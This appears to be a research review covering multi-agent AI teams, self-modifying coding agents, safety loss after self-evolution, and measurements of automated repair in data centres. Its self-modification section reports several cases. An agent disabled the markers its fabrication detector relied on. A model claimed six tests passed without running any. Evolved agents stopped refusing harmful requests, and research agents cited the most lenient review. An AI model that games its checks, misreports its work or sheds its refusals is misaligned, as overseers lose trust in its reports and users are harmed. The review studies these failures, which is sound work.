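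With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the teams' programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points below that of the single agents' programs, equivalent to missing 16 or 17 more of the 28 patients. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the others had gaps of 12 to 17. A model's results when working alone, or even in a team on another task, were therefore a poor predictor of how a team would behave.

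The records of the sepsis task suggest a reason. Agents in teams were less likely to run the complete program on real data, so they were less likely to discover that it was missing patients. Those that did were also less likely to fix it. Some treated the problem as somebody else's job. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility and have studied it since the 1960s in bystanders, who are slower to help in an emergency when other people are present.

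Across all five models, the average gap on the sepsis task was 24 percentage points. It fell to 4 points once the researchers controlled for whether anyone had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it. This is good evidence that these behaviours explain the gap, but not proof, because the researchers did not assign them at random and the separate AI model that labelled the records had access to each run's outcome, though it had to support every label with a quotation. On the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

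Having agents review each other's work did not reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems in the whole system. A group chat helped two of the models somewhat on the sepsis task but was unreliable overall. The most effective change was to have the manager write down the safety requirements for the whole system before dividing up the work, then make one agent responsible for meeting them, with authority to change any file. On the sepsis task, this brought the teams back to about the level of a single agent.

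Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and their agents were building new programs, not repairing live services. But repair work is easy to divide the same way, with one agent diagnosing the fault, another writing the patch and a third reviewing it. Each agent could do its part properly without any of them checking whether the service worked again for its users.

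## Experiments with AI agents that modify themselves

A faulty patch damages one program, but a faulty change to an agent's own editing tool can affect every patch the agent writes afterwards, including later changes to itself. Tests of repair tools don't measure this risk, because the tool stays the same while it works on other software. Since 2025, researchers have built agents that rewrite parts of themselves, and have mostly measured how well the agents program. Far fewer experiments have checked what the agents lose when they change themselves.

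### What an agent can change

The program around an AI agent's language model is often called a scaffold. It gives the model its instructions, stores its memory, runs its tools and sets the workflow, or order of steps. An agent can change all of these by writing text or code. To change the model itself, the agent has to train it further, which alters its weights, the numbers that determine its answers.

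The easiest change is for an agent to save a note about what worked, which it reads before its next task. Agents can also write new tools while they work, as *Live-SWE-Agent* does when solving a software problem, according to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the Self-Improving Coding Agent, which edits its entire codebase. A person can read and reverse any of these changes. An engineer can also reverse a change to a model's weights by restoring a saved copy, but comparing the old and new weights reveals little about how the model's behaviour has changed.

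### One cycle of the Darwin Gödel Machine

The best-known experiment of this kind used benchmark tests in place of the proofs that a Gödel machine needs. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started from one deliberately simple coding agent that used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It had one tool for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. The editing tool could only overwrite whole files, so the model had to rewrite every line to correct one.

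In each cycle, the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier versions. A version is more likely to be picked if it has a high score and less likely if it already has many children, but every version has some chance. The parent reads the logs of its own attempts at the benchmark and proposes a new feature. In one cycle, it proposed a command that replaces a single passage of text. The command makes no change if the passage is missing or occurs more than once, since it might then edit the wrong place. The parent wrote this command into a copy of its own code and added tests for it.

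The system then tests the new version on ten programming tasks and discards it if it no longer runs or can no longer edit code. Otherwise, the system tests it on another 50 tasks, and the most promising versions are tested on 200 in total. A version that passes the first stage enters the archive even if it scores lower than its parent. The version with the new replacement command became the ancestor of many later ones.

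After 80 cycles over about two weeks, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks from SWE-bench, up from 20%. In a separate run on Polyglot, a benchmark of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. These results are from 2025, and current models start far higher.

In one control run, the unchanged starting agent wrote all the modifications, so only the programming agents could improve. Scores in that run rose early, then improved more slowly. Another run had no archive and always built on the latest working version. Both ended with lower scores than the full system, which is good evidence that the gains did not come only from making many attempts.

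The comparison with human developers is less controlled, because nobody gave them the same simple starting agent and the same two weeks to improve it. The best agent roughly matched the leading open-source agent whose SWE-bench results others had reproduced, and it beat Aider, a coding agent that people had developed and tested against Polyglot for over a year. Because the starting agent was so basic, part of the gain may have come from adding features that human designers already used.

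Selecting versions by their scores also exaggerates progress, because a version that scores highest on a few tasks probably owes its score partly to luck. The improvement was 24 percentage points on the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided the search, but almost a third less, 16.5 points, on the full benchmark, where luck averages out.

Much of the improvement carried over to another benchmark and to a newer model. The agent that had evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's score. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19% for the starting agent using the same model.

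The Darwin Gödel Machine could not change its benchmark, its rules for choosing parents or the model's weights, so it resembles the case with a permanent check in the earlier arithmetic. In a smaller experiment by the same team, an agent got around a fixed test by changing the evidence the test relied on.

### A perfect score without a repair

Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes made up tool calls and their results when given long inputs. In one case it reported that six tests had passed when it had not run any. Zhang and colleagues ran the Darwin Gödel Machine on this problem for 150 cycles.

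To detect invented tool use, the researchers had the scaffold record each real tool call with special markers. If those markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call instead of making one. For each task, an agent could earn up to one point for not imitating tool calls and up to one more for actually using its tools, so a perfect average was 2.

One version scored 1.67 by improving the records and removing invented results from the text. Another scored 2.0 after only two modifications in its lineage, but it had stopped recording the markers, despite instructions not to change them. With no markers to imitate, the model could keep inventing results without the detector finding them.

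The new code does not look like sabotage. It replaces the text markers with a tidier, structured record, and a comment describes it that way. The modifying agent could have produced this result without intending to cheat. If it generated many variations and one of them stopped the detector from working, a rule that favours high scores would select that one. The agents could not see the detector's code, and the team found that this kind of result was more common when they could.

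The detector was intact, but the agent controlled the records it read, so a check can fail even when the agent cannot edit it. A self-repairing server that writes its own health log could defeat a check that relies on that log in the same way. This is only one documented case, so it is little evidence of how often self-modifying agents defeat their own checks.

### Stronger successors

The 2026 successors changed how the search works. The Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses which agents to modify partly by how well their descendants have done, because an agent with a mediocre score may still be a good starting point. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) kept that idea and gave the modifying agent better evidence. Earlier systems showed the modifying agent one failed attempt at one task. The Mendel Gödel Machine can also show it one agent's attempts at two tasks, or two agents'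 attempts at the same task.

The benefit is a better diagnosis. If ten parts of an agent were involved in a failed task and one is faulty, an editor that picks a part at random has a one in ten chance of finding the fault. If another failure with the same cause involved only three of those parts, picking among those three raises the chance to one in three. In the earlier model of imperfect repair, this raises s, the chance that an attempt removes a fault. It does not necessarily lower b, the chance that the attempt adds one, because the same AI model still writes the change.

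Both systems started from the same agent and had the same budget of 200 evaluations and 24 self-modifications. The first row of the table shows how the agents did on the benchmark they had evolved on, and the other two show how the same agents did, without further changes, on benchmarks that were new to them.

| Benchmark | Starting agent | Huxley-Gödel Machine | Mendel Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
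| Polyglot | 50.8% | 77.9% | 93.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 16.7% | 13.3% | 26.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 41.7% | 43.3% | 55.0% |

The Huxley-Gödel Machine's agent gained 27 points on Polyglot but did slightly worse than its unmodified ancestor on SWE-bench Pro, which uses larger and harder programs. The drop may be chance, since the percentages fit a sample of 60 tasks, in which case the agent would have solved only two fewer than its ancestor. Still, almost none of the gain on Polyglot carried over. The agent's changes to its own design seem to have the same problem as plausible patches, which pass the tests used to check them but may not be correct.

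The Mendel Gödel Machine's improvements transferred much better. With a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, its agent solved 96.9% of the full Polyglot benchmark. In a separate run on SWE-bench Verified, it beat the Huxley-Gödel Machine by 78.3% to 73.3%, a difference of three tasks out of 60. The main uncertainty is how much luck contributed to these results, because the cost of the experiments limited the number of independent runs.

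No group of human developers tried to improve the starting agent, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have done better or caused fewer failures. Liu and colleagues did not audit the safety of the evolved agents. They ran everything in isolated containers without network access, and warned that a bad self-edit can persist in an agent's descendants.

According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), two other systems, Gödel Agent and the later Hyperagents, can also edit the procedure that produces their modifications. This might speed up improvement, but a mistake in that procedure would affect how the system makes every subsequent change.

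### Safety before and after self-modification

Programming benchmarks don't measure whether an agent still refuses dangerous requests after modifying itself. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. They use "misevolution" for cases where an agent's changes to itself lead to harmful behaviour that nobody intended, and they looked for it in the model's weights, memory, tools and workflow.

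Some of the tested models had updated their own weights by training on tasks they generated. These included four versions of Absolute-Zero, built on Qwen2.5 models with 7 or 14 billion parameters, and AgentGen, built on a Llama model with 70 billion. Every model became less safe on the tests it took. A third system, SEAgent, operates a computer through its screen and trains on tasks based on its recent failures. After training, it carried out harmful instructions it had previously refused and clicked on phishing websites it had previously avoided.

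A model can become less safe even when its new training data contains nothing harmful, because its safe behaviour depends partly on earlier training, which new training for a different purpose can overwrite. A short course of safety training afterwards raised one Absolute-Zero model's rate of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, which was still below its original level.

The memory experiment used SE-Agent, a coding agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B. It worked on SWE-bench for three rounds and wrote down strategies that had helped. The researchers then asked it to write harmful programs, with and without those notes. The workflow experiment used AFlow, which rearranges the steps an agent follows and keeps the arrangements that score well. AFlow spent 20 rounds improving a workflow for short programming problems, using Qwen2.5-72B.

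| Change | Measure | Before | After | After, with a safety reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes on coding strategies | Harmful requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Notes on coding strategies | Successful attacks | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| New workflow | Harmful requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| New workflow | Successful attacks | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |
| Records of past customers | Unsafe responses | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |

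The reminders were short additions to the instructions, such as one telling the agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself. They improved safety in every case but never restored it to its original level.

The comparison with an unchanged agent is clear for the first two changes, but with the coding notes, any long passage of programming advice might have made the model less likely to refuse. A control test with notes of the same length from another source would show whether the agent's own experience mattered. The practical result for an operator is the same either way, since an agent with a memory will always carry such notes.

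The new workflow, which looked harmless, asked the model for three separate answers and then had it choose the best. When the request was for malicious software, the model tended to choose the most detailed answer. In one example, the agent chose a version that communicated with an attacker's server over one that only printed messages. Choosing the most complete program is a sensible way to do well on a programming benchmark, and the benchmark contained no requests where completeness was dangerous.

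The last row of the table comes from 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. The researchers wrote a history of past actions and ratings for each case, and seven models then responded to a new customer or patient. In one medical case, reassurance had earned good ratings before, so the agent recommended deep breathing to someone who had been shot. The researchers designed the histories to invite this mistake, so the 71.8% average shows how strongly misleading experience can influence an agent but doesn't estimate how often agents acquire such experience.

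Unlike the other tests, the tests of tools had no before-and-after comparison. In 25 cases, an agent first did a harmless task that might lead it to write a tool, and then a similar task where security mattered. Eight models behaved unsafely in 56% to 76% of cases. Sometimes the tool was vulnerable, and sometimes the agent used a sound tool without the necessary checks. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the results and also had the lowest unsafe rate, so its own score is somewhat suspect. The experiment did not include agents that wrote a new program each time, or human programmers doing the same tasks. It therefore shows that agents often store and reuse insecure code, but not that reuse made them less secure.

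Agents were even worse at screening tools from elsewhere. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in 371 copies of popular open-source projects and asked six models to turn them into tools. The most careful model refused 7.3% of the samples. Telling it to assess safety first raised its refusal rate to 69%, so much of the failure came from not checking.

### Spreading a mistake and losing a safeguard

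These results mix two problems that need different remedies. One is an insecure tool in the agent's collection, where a single defect can cause harm wherever the agent uses the tool. For instance, a program for unpacking files may be harmless with trusted files but later let an attacker overwrite important ones. Better tests can find such a defect, and correcting the tool corrects every future use.

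An agent that stops refusing harmful requests shows no defect in its ordinary work. SE-Agent's notes could have made it better at every programming task it was given, and a gate that accepts changes by their effect on programming scores would correctly approve them by that measure. To detect the loss of refusals, developers have to test the agent on a separate set of dangerous requests after each change. The missing markers in the Darwin Gödel Machine's experiment are an even harder problem, because that change affected the means of detection.

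The important refusals for a repair agent are mundane, such as declining to delete a database that has no backup. Shao and colleagues did not test such refusals, but their results are a reason to retest them whenever the agent's memory or workflow changes, even if its safety rules stay the same.

People also learn bad habits from how others reward them. A service employee who gets high ratings for refunds may start offering them too freely. None of these experiments put people through the same histories, so they can't show whether agents are more susceptible than people. But what one agent learns can immediately reach every copy that shares its memory.

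### How errors build up

Safety declined at different speeds in the experiments. When Shao and colleagues tested two self-training models every ten steps over 200 steps, the decline was gradual. In a simulation of 100 customer-service conversations, an agent with a memory stayed about as safe as before until round 60, then suddenly became much less safe. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and drawn a general rule from this. Someone checking only every few hundred conversations could have missed the change for a long time. The simulation used only ten test questions at each point, so the timing is more informative than the exact rates.

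The Darwin Gödel Machine limited the damage from bad self-modifications by keeping an archive of old versions. Without the archive, one bad change made later improvements harder because every new version descended from it. With the archive, the system still produced its best agent from a line that included two versions worse than their parents. Errors therefore don't have to build up over a series of changes if the system can return to an earlier version and can tell which versions are better.

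OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Under the constant-hazard model described earlier, doubling a task's length squares the success rate, so the rate for the longer tasks would have been about 21%. In March the two rates were 23% and 13%, and the model would have given about 5% for the longer tasks.

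Success fell much more slowly than simple compounding predicts. Agents may notice and correct many of their mistakes. The slower decline could also result from mixing easy and hard tasks, as Zhao described. OpenAI's researchers also choose which tasks to give agents, and they may assign long ones only when they look manageable.

### Voting over a million steps

On some tasks, a system can keep errors down almost indefinitely. Meyerson and colleagues showed this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of discs between three pegs. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves, and their system made every one correctly. Each call to a language model chose only one move, and they repeated the call until one answer led by enough votes.

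The arithmetic explains why voting is so effective here. Suppose that each call is right with probability p, that calls are independent, and that all wrong calls give the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. If voting continues until one answer is k votes ahead, the wrong answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + (p/(1 − p))^k).

If a single call is right 99% of the time, using one call per move gives a 37% chance of getting through 100 moves without a mistake and practically no chance of reaching a million. Requiring a three-vote lead cuts the error rate to about one in a million per move, which gives about a 34% chance of finishing the puzzle without a mistake. A four-vote lead raises that chance to about 99% and takes only about four calls per move. Each extra vote required divides the error rate by roughly 99, so the number of calls needed per move grows very slowly with the length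 of the task.

All of this depends on specific properties of the puzzle. Its current position contains all the information the next call needs, and the instructions supplied a rule that determines the correct move. Any two correct answers are identical, so a program can count votes by comparing answers. Deciding how to improve an agent's own code has none of these properties. Many different changes might be good, the effects may appear only much later, and nobody can list the steps in advance.

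Voting also works only if most calls are right at every step. If one step misleads the model so that only 40% of calls are correct, requiring a lead of four votes lowers the right answer's chance of winning to about 16%. AFlow's workflow also collected several answers and selected one, but it favoured detailed ones, so repeated attempts made harmful results more likely. Splitting up a task and voting is therefore best suited to routine parts of repair, such as checking each of a thousand configuration lines against a fixed rule.

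### AI agents doing AI research

If AI agents can do the research that produces better models, self-modification extends beyond scaffolds. OpenAI reports that its agents succeeded without help 79% of the time when they monitored training runs, 35% when they launched them, and 25% when they wrote code for the systems that serve models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work that seemed finished could still contain mistakes that took people considerable effort to correct.

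The rise from 23% to 46% since March compares newer agents with older ones, but the set of tasks was not fixed. OpenAI warned that part of the rise may reflect changes in what researchers chose to delegate (Infobae, *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la*, 2026). The figures also do not include people attempting the same tasks. Human time is used only to measure a task's length, and a human engineer would not succeed at every task either.

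The closest thing to a comparison with people is a small survey, reported by Infobae, in which 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers said they would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer who had a model from 2024. This is strong evidence that they find the agents useful. It doesn't show that an agent working alone would make fewer mistakes than the engineer, because the researchers would be there to catch the model's mistakes.

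People also supplied most of the ideas. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the researchers responsible for the main phase of training credited people with every idea they considered central. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, one of them credited OpenAI's coding agent Codex with identifying key insights. Another said their own idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change.

When success is easy to measure, agents find real improvements, though often small ones. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch project, in which agents adjusted the code for training a small language model. The changes that worked included new constants for the training procedure and a new random seed, the number that determines the random choices in a run. A lucky seed improves one score without improving the method, so a system that accepted changes on a single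 measurement would accumulate changes that scored well by chance.

*Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train an image classifier quickly. The organisers ran each solution 200 times to reduce the effect of luck. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 improved on a solution by the researcher Keller Jordan, mostly by shortening the training schedule from 10.5 passes through the data to between 9 and 9.75. Claude Fable added new ideas to a stronger solution. The agents started from human work, so the contest measured what they could add to it, not whether they could have produced it.

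*ResearchGym* (2026) criticises the many benchmarks that have no human baseline, because without one it is hard to see how close agents are to human ability. In November the research group Epoch AI gave six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its own work. None of them met the standard it expects of its employees (Epoch AI, *Our latest work*, 2026).

Open-ended research is harder to score, because nobody can say in advance what a good answer looks like. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* presents two case studies that took their questions from unpublished papers, so the agents could not look up the answers. According to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*, the agents had six days, and the unpublished papers' human authors graded the results as they would conference submissions.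 They gave the agents' two papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both. Two papers are a small sample, and the graders had already formed their own views on the questions. But they complained about weak experiments and unsupported conclusions, which are faults whatever answer a grader prefers.

The agents had reviewed their own drafts as they worked, using several automated reviewing tools. On one paper, ten rounds of self-review never produced a recommendation to accept, and the reviews raised many of the problems that the human graders later found. The agents mostly kept going in the same direction anyway, and both stopped with more than half of their money unspent. When the reviewing tools disagreed, the agents gave too much weight to the most lenient one and cited it in their final reports. In a self-modifying system, a later agent could read such a report and build on the work with too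 much confidence.

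## Measurements of automatic repair and operator error in service

Researchers choose the faults when they test a repair tool. Field records from working services show which faults occur in practice and what happens to them, but they seldom show how a person and a program each handled the same fault.

### What operators get wrong

*Why Do Internet Services Fail, and What Can Be Done About It?* (Oppenheimer, Ganapathi and Patterson, 2003) examined the failure records of three large internet services: a portal, a company that hosted content for others, and a site whose users mostly read data and seldom changed it. The main records covered seven months at the portal, three at the hosting company and six at the third site. For the portal and the hosting company, the researchers could compare failures of single components with service failures, which users might have noticed.

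At the portal, 296 component failures led to 40 service failures, and at the hosting company, 205 led to 56. Spare machines and other defences prevented the rest from causing service failures. Faulty hardware and software caused more component failures than operators did, but operator error was the leading cause of service failures at both companies. At the third site, network problems caused 76% of service failures.

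Redundancy hid machine faults much better than operator errors. A spare can replace a failed server, but operators often edit files that control the whole service, so a mistake in one of these files affects the spares too. Such a mistake causes the kind of common-cause failure described earlier.

At each service, more than half of the operator errors that affected users were wrong configurations, and at one service nearly all were. At the portal, an operator once set up an email server without a program that looked up user names, not realising that newsgroup posts passed through that server and needed the program. The server silently discarded the posts until users noticed that they were missing. Operator errors tended to take longer to repair than other failures, although repair times depended partly on how urgent the staff thought each problem was.

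Most of these errors happened while operators were making planned changes, such as upgrading software or replacing hardware, and only a few while they were repairing other faults. A system that took over every repair but left planned changes to people would therefore prevent few of these errors. It could still shorten the resulting outages if it detected a bad change and reversed it.

Older studies mostly give similar figures. According to Oppenheimer and colleagues, in 1986 Jim Gray attributed 42% of failures in Tandem's fault-tolerant computers to operators and 25% to software, close to the shares at the portal and the hosting company, but his 1989 figures were 15% for operators and 55% for software. Two studies of the US telephone network attributed more than half of outages to human error. In one study, those outages accounted for only about 30% of the time customers lost, while in the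 other, which used later data, they accounted for more than half.

Gray counted the last component to fail before an outage as its cause, whereas Oppenheimer and colleagues counted the first. They found that operators often filled in the failure database incorrectly, so they read the written account of each problem instead of relying on the recorded cause.

Recent figures come mainly from the Uptime Institute, which tracks data centre outages. ITdaily's *Human Errors Remain Main Cause of Data Center Power Outages* gives the institute's 2025 estimate that people played a direct or indirect part in 66% to 80% of serious incidents. This measure is much broader than the one from 2003 because it includes indirect roles. More than half of the major outages involved power supplies, not software. ITWeb Africa's *Uptime Announces Annual Outage Analysis Report 2026* (2026) reports that failure to follow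 established procedures was the leading cause of outages related to human error. FMLink's *Uptime’s 7th annual data center outage analysis shows improvement but new risks* (2025) reports that the share of such outages with that cause rose by ten percentage points in 2025.

Human error can account for a larger share of failures without people making more mistakes. Suppose a service has 100 failures a year, 40 caused by operators and 60 by machines. If automation prevents 50 of the machine failures, the operators' share rises from 40% to 80%, though they still cause 40 failures a year. The Uptime figures are consistent with this pattern. ITdaily reports that 53% of the organisations surveyed had suffered an outage in the previous three years, down from 78% in 2020.

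### Facebook's network repairs

Facebook's figures for automatic repair look far better than any laboratory results. Meza, Xu and colleagues report in *A Large Scale Study of Data Center Network Reliability* how the company's software handled failed network devices from 1 April to 1 May 2018. The devices included rack switches, which connect the servers in a rack, fabric switches, which connect the racks, and core devices, which connect data centres.

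| Device | Failures repaired by software | Average wait | Average repair time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rack switch | 99.7% | 1 day | 2.9 seconds |
| Fabric switch | 99.5% | 3 days | 4.5 seconds |
| Core device | 75% | 4 minutes | 30.1 seconds |

Facebook's engineers assigned each repair a priority, and most problems with rack and fabric switches could safely wait for days. A technician could have fixed them in that time, so the software probably helped there mainly by saving labour, not by reacting faster than a person. Problems with core devices were urgent, but the software was much less successful at repairing them, largely because many of the devices ran their manufacturers' own programs, which were incompatible with the repair software.

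Most of the repairs were simple. Half of them turned a port, the socket where a cable plugs into a device, off and on again after it stopped responding. Another 32.4% restarted the service that backed up a device's configuration file and reconnected to it. A switch can usually keep carrying traffic while its backup is failing, so many of these faults would not have affected users soon.

Some of the cases counted as repairs were handovers to technicians. In 4.5% of cases, the software collected details of a failed fan and alerted a technician. In another 4.0%, it collected details of a device that had stopped responding and assigned the job to a technician. If these proportions held for rack switches, the software fixed about 91% of their failures by itself, rather than 99.7%.

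Meza and colleagues also studied thousands of incidents between 2011 and 2018 in which network problems disrupted other software. These incidents either happened before Facebook introduced automatic repair or involved failures that it missed or could not fix.

| Cause of incident | Share |
|---|---|
| Maintenance | 17% |
| Faulty hardware | 13% |
| Misconfiguration | 13% |
| Software bugs | 12% |
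| Accidents, such as disconnecting the wrong device | 11% |
| Too little capacity | 5% |
| Undetermined | 29% |

Meza and colleagues conclude that human errors caused about twice as many incidents as hardware did, but they count both bugs and misconfiguration as human errors. An estimate of operators' mistakes would instead count misconfiguration and accidents, which together caused 24% of incidents. The share would be 41% if operators' mistakes also caused every maintenance incident, and higher if they caused some of the undetermined ones.

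Comparing Facebook's two network designs comes closer to measuring the effect of automation. In the older design, a person had to restart an unresponsive switch. In the newer one, software monitored the switches and tried to repair them. In 2017 the older network had 1.87 times as many incidents as the newer one, even though the newer one had 50% more devices. Per device, the older network had 2.8 times as many incidents. The newer devices also caused 66% fewer of the most severe incidents.

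The reduction in incidents can't be attributed entirely to automatic repair, because Facebook changed several things at once. The newer network used simpler switches with the company's own software, and its layout let control programs shift work among the switches. Any of these changes might have reduced incidents without automatic repair.

Better human procedures also made a large difference. In the older network, the devices that joined groups of switches averaged 1.7 incidents each in 2013 and 1.5 in 2014. Operators had often worked on equipment that was still carrying traffic. In 2015 engineers tightened the rules for these devices and added checks that operators had moved the traffic elsewhere first. The average time between incidents rose about a hundredfold from 2014 to 2016, though Facebook was also retiring these devices then, which may have contributed. Any automatic system would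 have looked better compared with the operators of 2014 than with those of 2016.

Self-repairing systems can make some repairs that people realistically cannot. Meza (2018), in *Large Scale Studies of Memory, Storage, and Network Failures*, tested software that stops a server from using faulty areas of its memory. The software cut the rate of memory errors by 67% on a cluster of thousands of servers. An operator could replace the memory module, but could hardly keep every program out of its faulty areas by hand.

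### Microsoft's randomised experiments

Microsoft obtained better evidence by assigning repairs at random. Its cloud service, Azure, runs customers' virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share a physical one. If the physical machine fails, every virtual machine on it stops. *Predictive and Adaptive Failure Mitigation to Avert Production Cloud VM Interruptions* (Levy, Yao and colleagues, 2020) describes Narya, a system that predicts such failures and tries to prevent the interruptions they cause.

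Microsoft's previous policy was already automatic. When a machine seemed likely to fail, the system stopped placing new virtual machines on it and tried to move the existing ones elsewhere without stopping them. It waited seven days for customers to finish with any that remained, then moved them by force and sent the machine for repair. Engineers had adjusted this policy for years, sometimes because a single customer complained.

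Narya chooses actions by experiment. It assigns each suspect machine at random to one of several actions and counts the interruptions over the following days or weeks. A machine that comes back with the same warning gets the same action, so that the effects of two actions don't mix. Once one action is clearly better, Narya uses it for all such machines. In a second mode, it gradually assigns more machines to the action that seems best, but keeps trying the others in case conditions change.

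In March 2020, Narya reduced interruptions from the hardware problems it covered by an estimated 26%, compared with the old policy. Choosing the best available action every time would have reduced them by 35%. Because assignment was random, neither group should have had easier faults, which makes it much more likely that the actions caused the difference. But the old policy was also a program, so the result does not show that Narya does better than people handling the same machines.

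The experiments indirectly tested the judgement of the engineers who had written the old rules and suggested the new actions. Some of that judgement was wrong. Engineers expected that reloading the operating system while preserving the virtual machines would help with a certain disk error. Narya tried this on 51 machines, and it never worked, because the machines did not meet the conditions for doing it safely. For another fault, the last step of the old policy was to force the remaining virtual machines to move. Returning the machine to normal use after the waiting period, rather than forcing the move, halved the interruptions associated with that fault.

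About 79% of the machines that Narya flagged had the suspected fault, and it predicted about 51% of the failures of the kinds it covered. Outdated prediction rules sometimes flagged many healthy machines in a short time. Levy and colleagues therefore limited how many machines Narya could take out of use at once, and they kept people analysing its results and watching for customer complaints about harm that its measure did not capture.

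Narya's successor went into operation in 2024. Microsoft's *Azure’s shift-left solution for preventing workload downtime* credits it with a further reduction of more than 36% in reboots. Microsoft does not describe a randomised comparison for that figure, so it is weaker evidence than the earlier experiments.

### Recovery during AI training

Fast repair is unusually important when training a large AI model, because thousands of processors work on one calculation and a single failure can stop them all. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites a Meta report of a hardware failure about every 2.78 hours on some 16,000 graphics processors (GPUs). If each failure took 90 minutes to diagnose and repair, the availability formula given earlier implies that such a cluster would do useful work only 65% of the time. Cutting that time to five minutes would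 raise the share to 97%.

ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, reached up to 97% productive time in a three-month training run on 9,600 GPUs. Its repair system, ByteRobust, usually replaces a suspect machine with a spare that is already prepared and restarts from a recent copy of the model. If a restart fails and the tests find nothing wrong with the hardware, it goes back to an earlier version of the engineers' code. ByteRobust's designers expected people to introduce faults throughout a long run and treated undoing those faults as a routine part of recovery.

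ByteRobust resolved 175 incidents in one training run and 125 in another. It resolved 12 and 14 of these, respectively, by returning to earlier code. These were automatic repairs of human mistakes, the kind that redundancy had failed to hide in the 2003 study. Another 20 and 31 incidents were changes that engineers wanted to make to the code or data, rather than faults, and ByteRobust restarted the training with the changes. The totals exclude incidents that none of the system's methods resolved, so they don't give a success rate.

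Wan and colleagues compared ByteRobust with a common diagnostic method that runs stress tests, chosen from the error messages, on the suspect hardware. For errors in CUDA, the software that runs calculations on the GPUs, ByteRobust took 93 seconds on average and the stress tests took 518. For errors in GPU memory, the times were 10 and 600 seconds. These times don't measure exactly the same thing, because ByteDance timed its own system from locating the fault to a successful restart, but timed only the tests for the other method. The stress tests could not find faults in the engineers' code, which could be removed by restoring the old code.

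The paper includes no matched training run in which operators did the repairs, but it gives examples of how long people needed. One communication failure took more than an hour and a half to diagnose manually. Finding GPUs that silently produced wrong results took more than eight hours of testing. In another case, ByteRobust removed a group of six machines and restarted the training, and background tests took several days to show that two of the machines had defective processors.

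That speed comes from accepting a less precise diagnosis. ByteRobust may remove a group of eight machines when only one or two are faulty, leaving six or seven healthy ones idle for a while. On a cluster of more than a thousand machines, this wastes much less machine time than leaving all of them idle during a search. An operator could follow the same strategy, so part of the benefit comes from the strategy rather than from automation. The tools can also do harm. One diagnostic program removed a setting that had kept the GPUs at a fixed speed, and training slowed down.

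The 97% does not hold for every kind of training. *Role-Based Fault Tolerance System for LLM RL Post-Training* (2025) tested a newer system on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts. Under extreme failure conditions, the system spent 80% of its time productively, 20% more than ByteRobust on the same task.

### Power lines

Electricity utilities in the United States and elsewhere use automatic switches to restore power after damage that software cannot repair. When a tree brings down a line, the switches cut off the damaged section and supply the customers beyond it from a neighbouring line, but a crew still has to mend the wire.

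In an invented example, a line serves 1,000 customers in four equal sections, and a tree damages the second. Without automation, everyone waits an hour for a crew to arrive and set the switches by hand, and the 250 customers on the damaged section wait another two hours for the repair. The outage totals 1,500 customer-hours. With automatic switches, 750 customers get their power back almost at once and the other 250 wait three hours, which halves the total to 750 customer-hours, although the crew still has to repair the damage.

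A utility can't run the same storm twice, so it has to estimate what would have happened with manual switching. If it assumes that the crew would have needed two hours to arrive, the saving in this example rises from 50% to 60%, even though the automatic switches did the same thing. The saving would be smaller compared with an operator who could work the switches remotely, and a fair test of automation would use that operator as the baseline instead of a crew that has to drive to the site.

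### Who gets the difficult faults

Engineers tend to automate the repairs that are common and easy to specify. Meza and colleagues say that Facebook focused automated repair on the types of device it had most of, and that its software passed the problems it could not fix to operators. Operators therefore get mostly exceptional problems, as in IBM's description of a largely automated service provider.

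Suppose a company's software handles 950 simple faults and repairs 99% of them, while its operators handle 50 hard faults and repair 70%. The software has the higher repair rate, but people are better at both kinds of fault if the operators would have repaired 99.5% of the simple ones and the software only 40% of the hard ones. The company might still prefer its arrangement, which leaves about five more simple faults unrepaired but spares its staff 950 repairs.

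Repair times have the same problem. At Facebook, the time engineers needed to resolve incidents grew with the network. Meza and colleagues attribute this partly to more review and testing of fixes before release. The slower process may have prevented further mistakes, but the engineers would still look worse in a comparison of speed alone. If automation also leaves operators with less practice, it may itself make them worse at handling the remaining faults.

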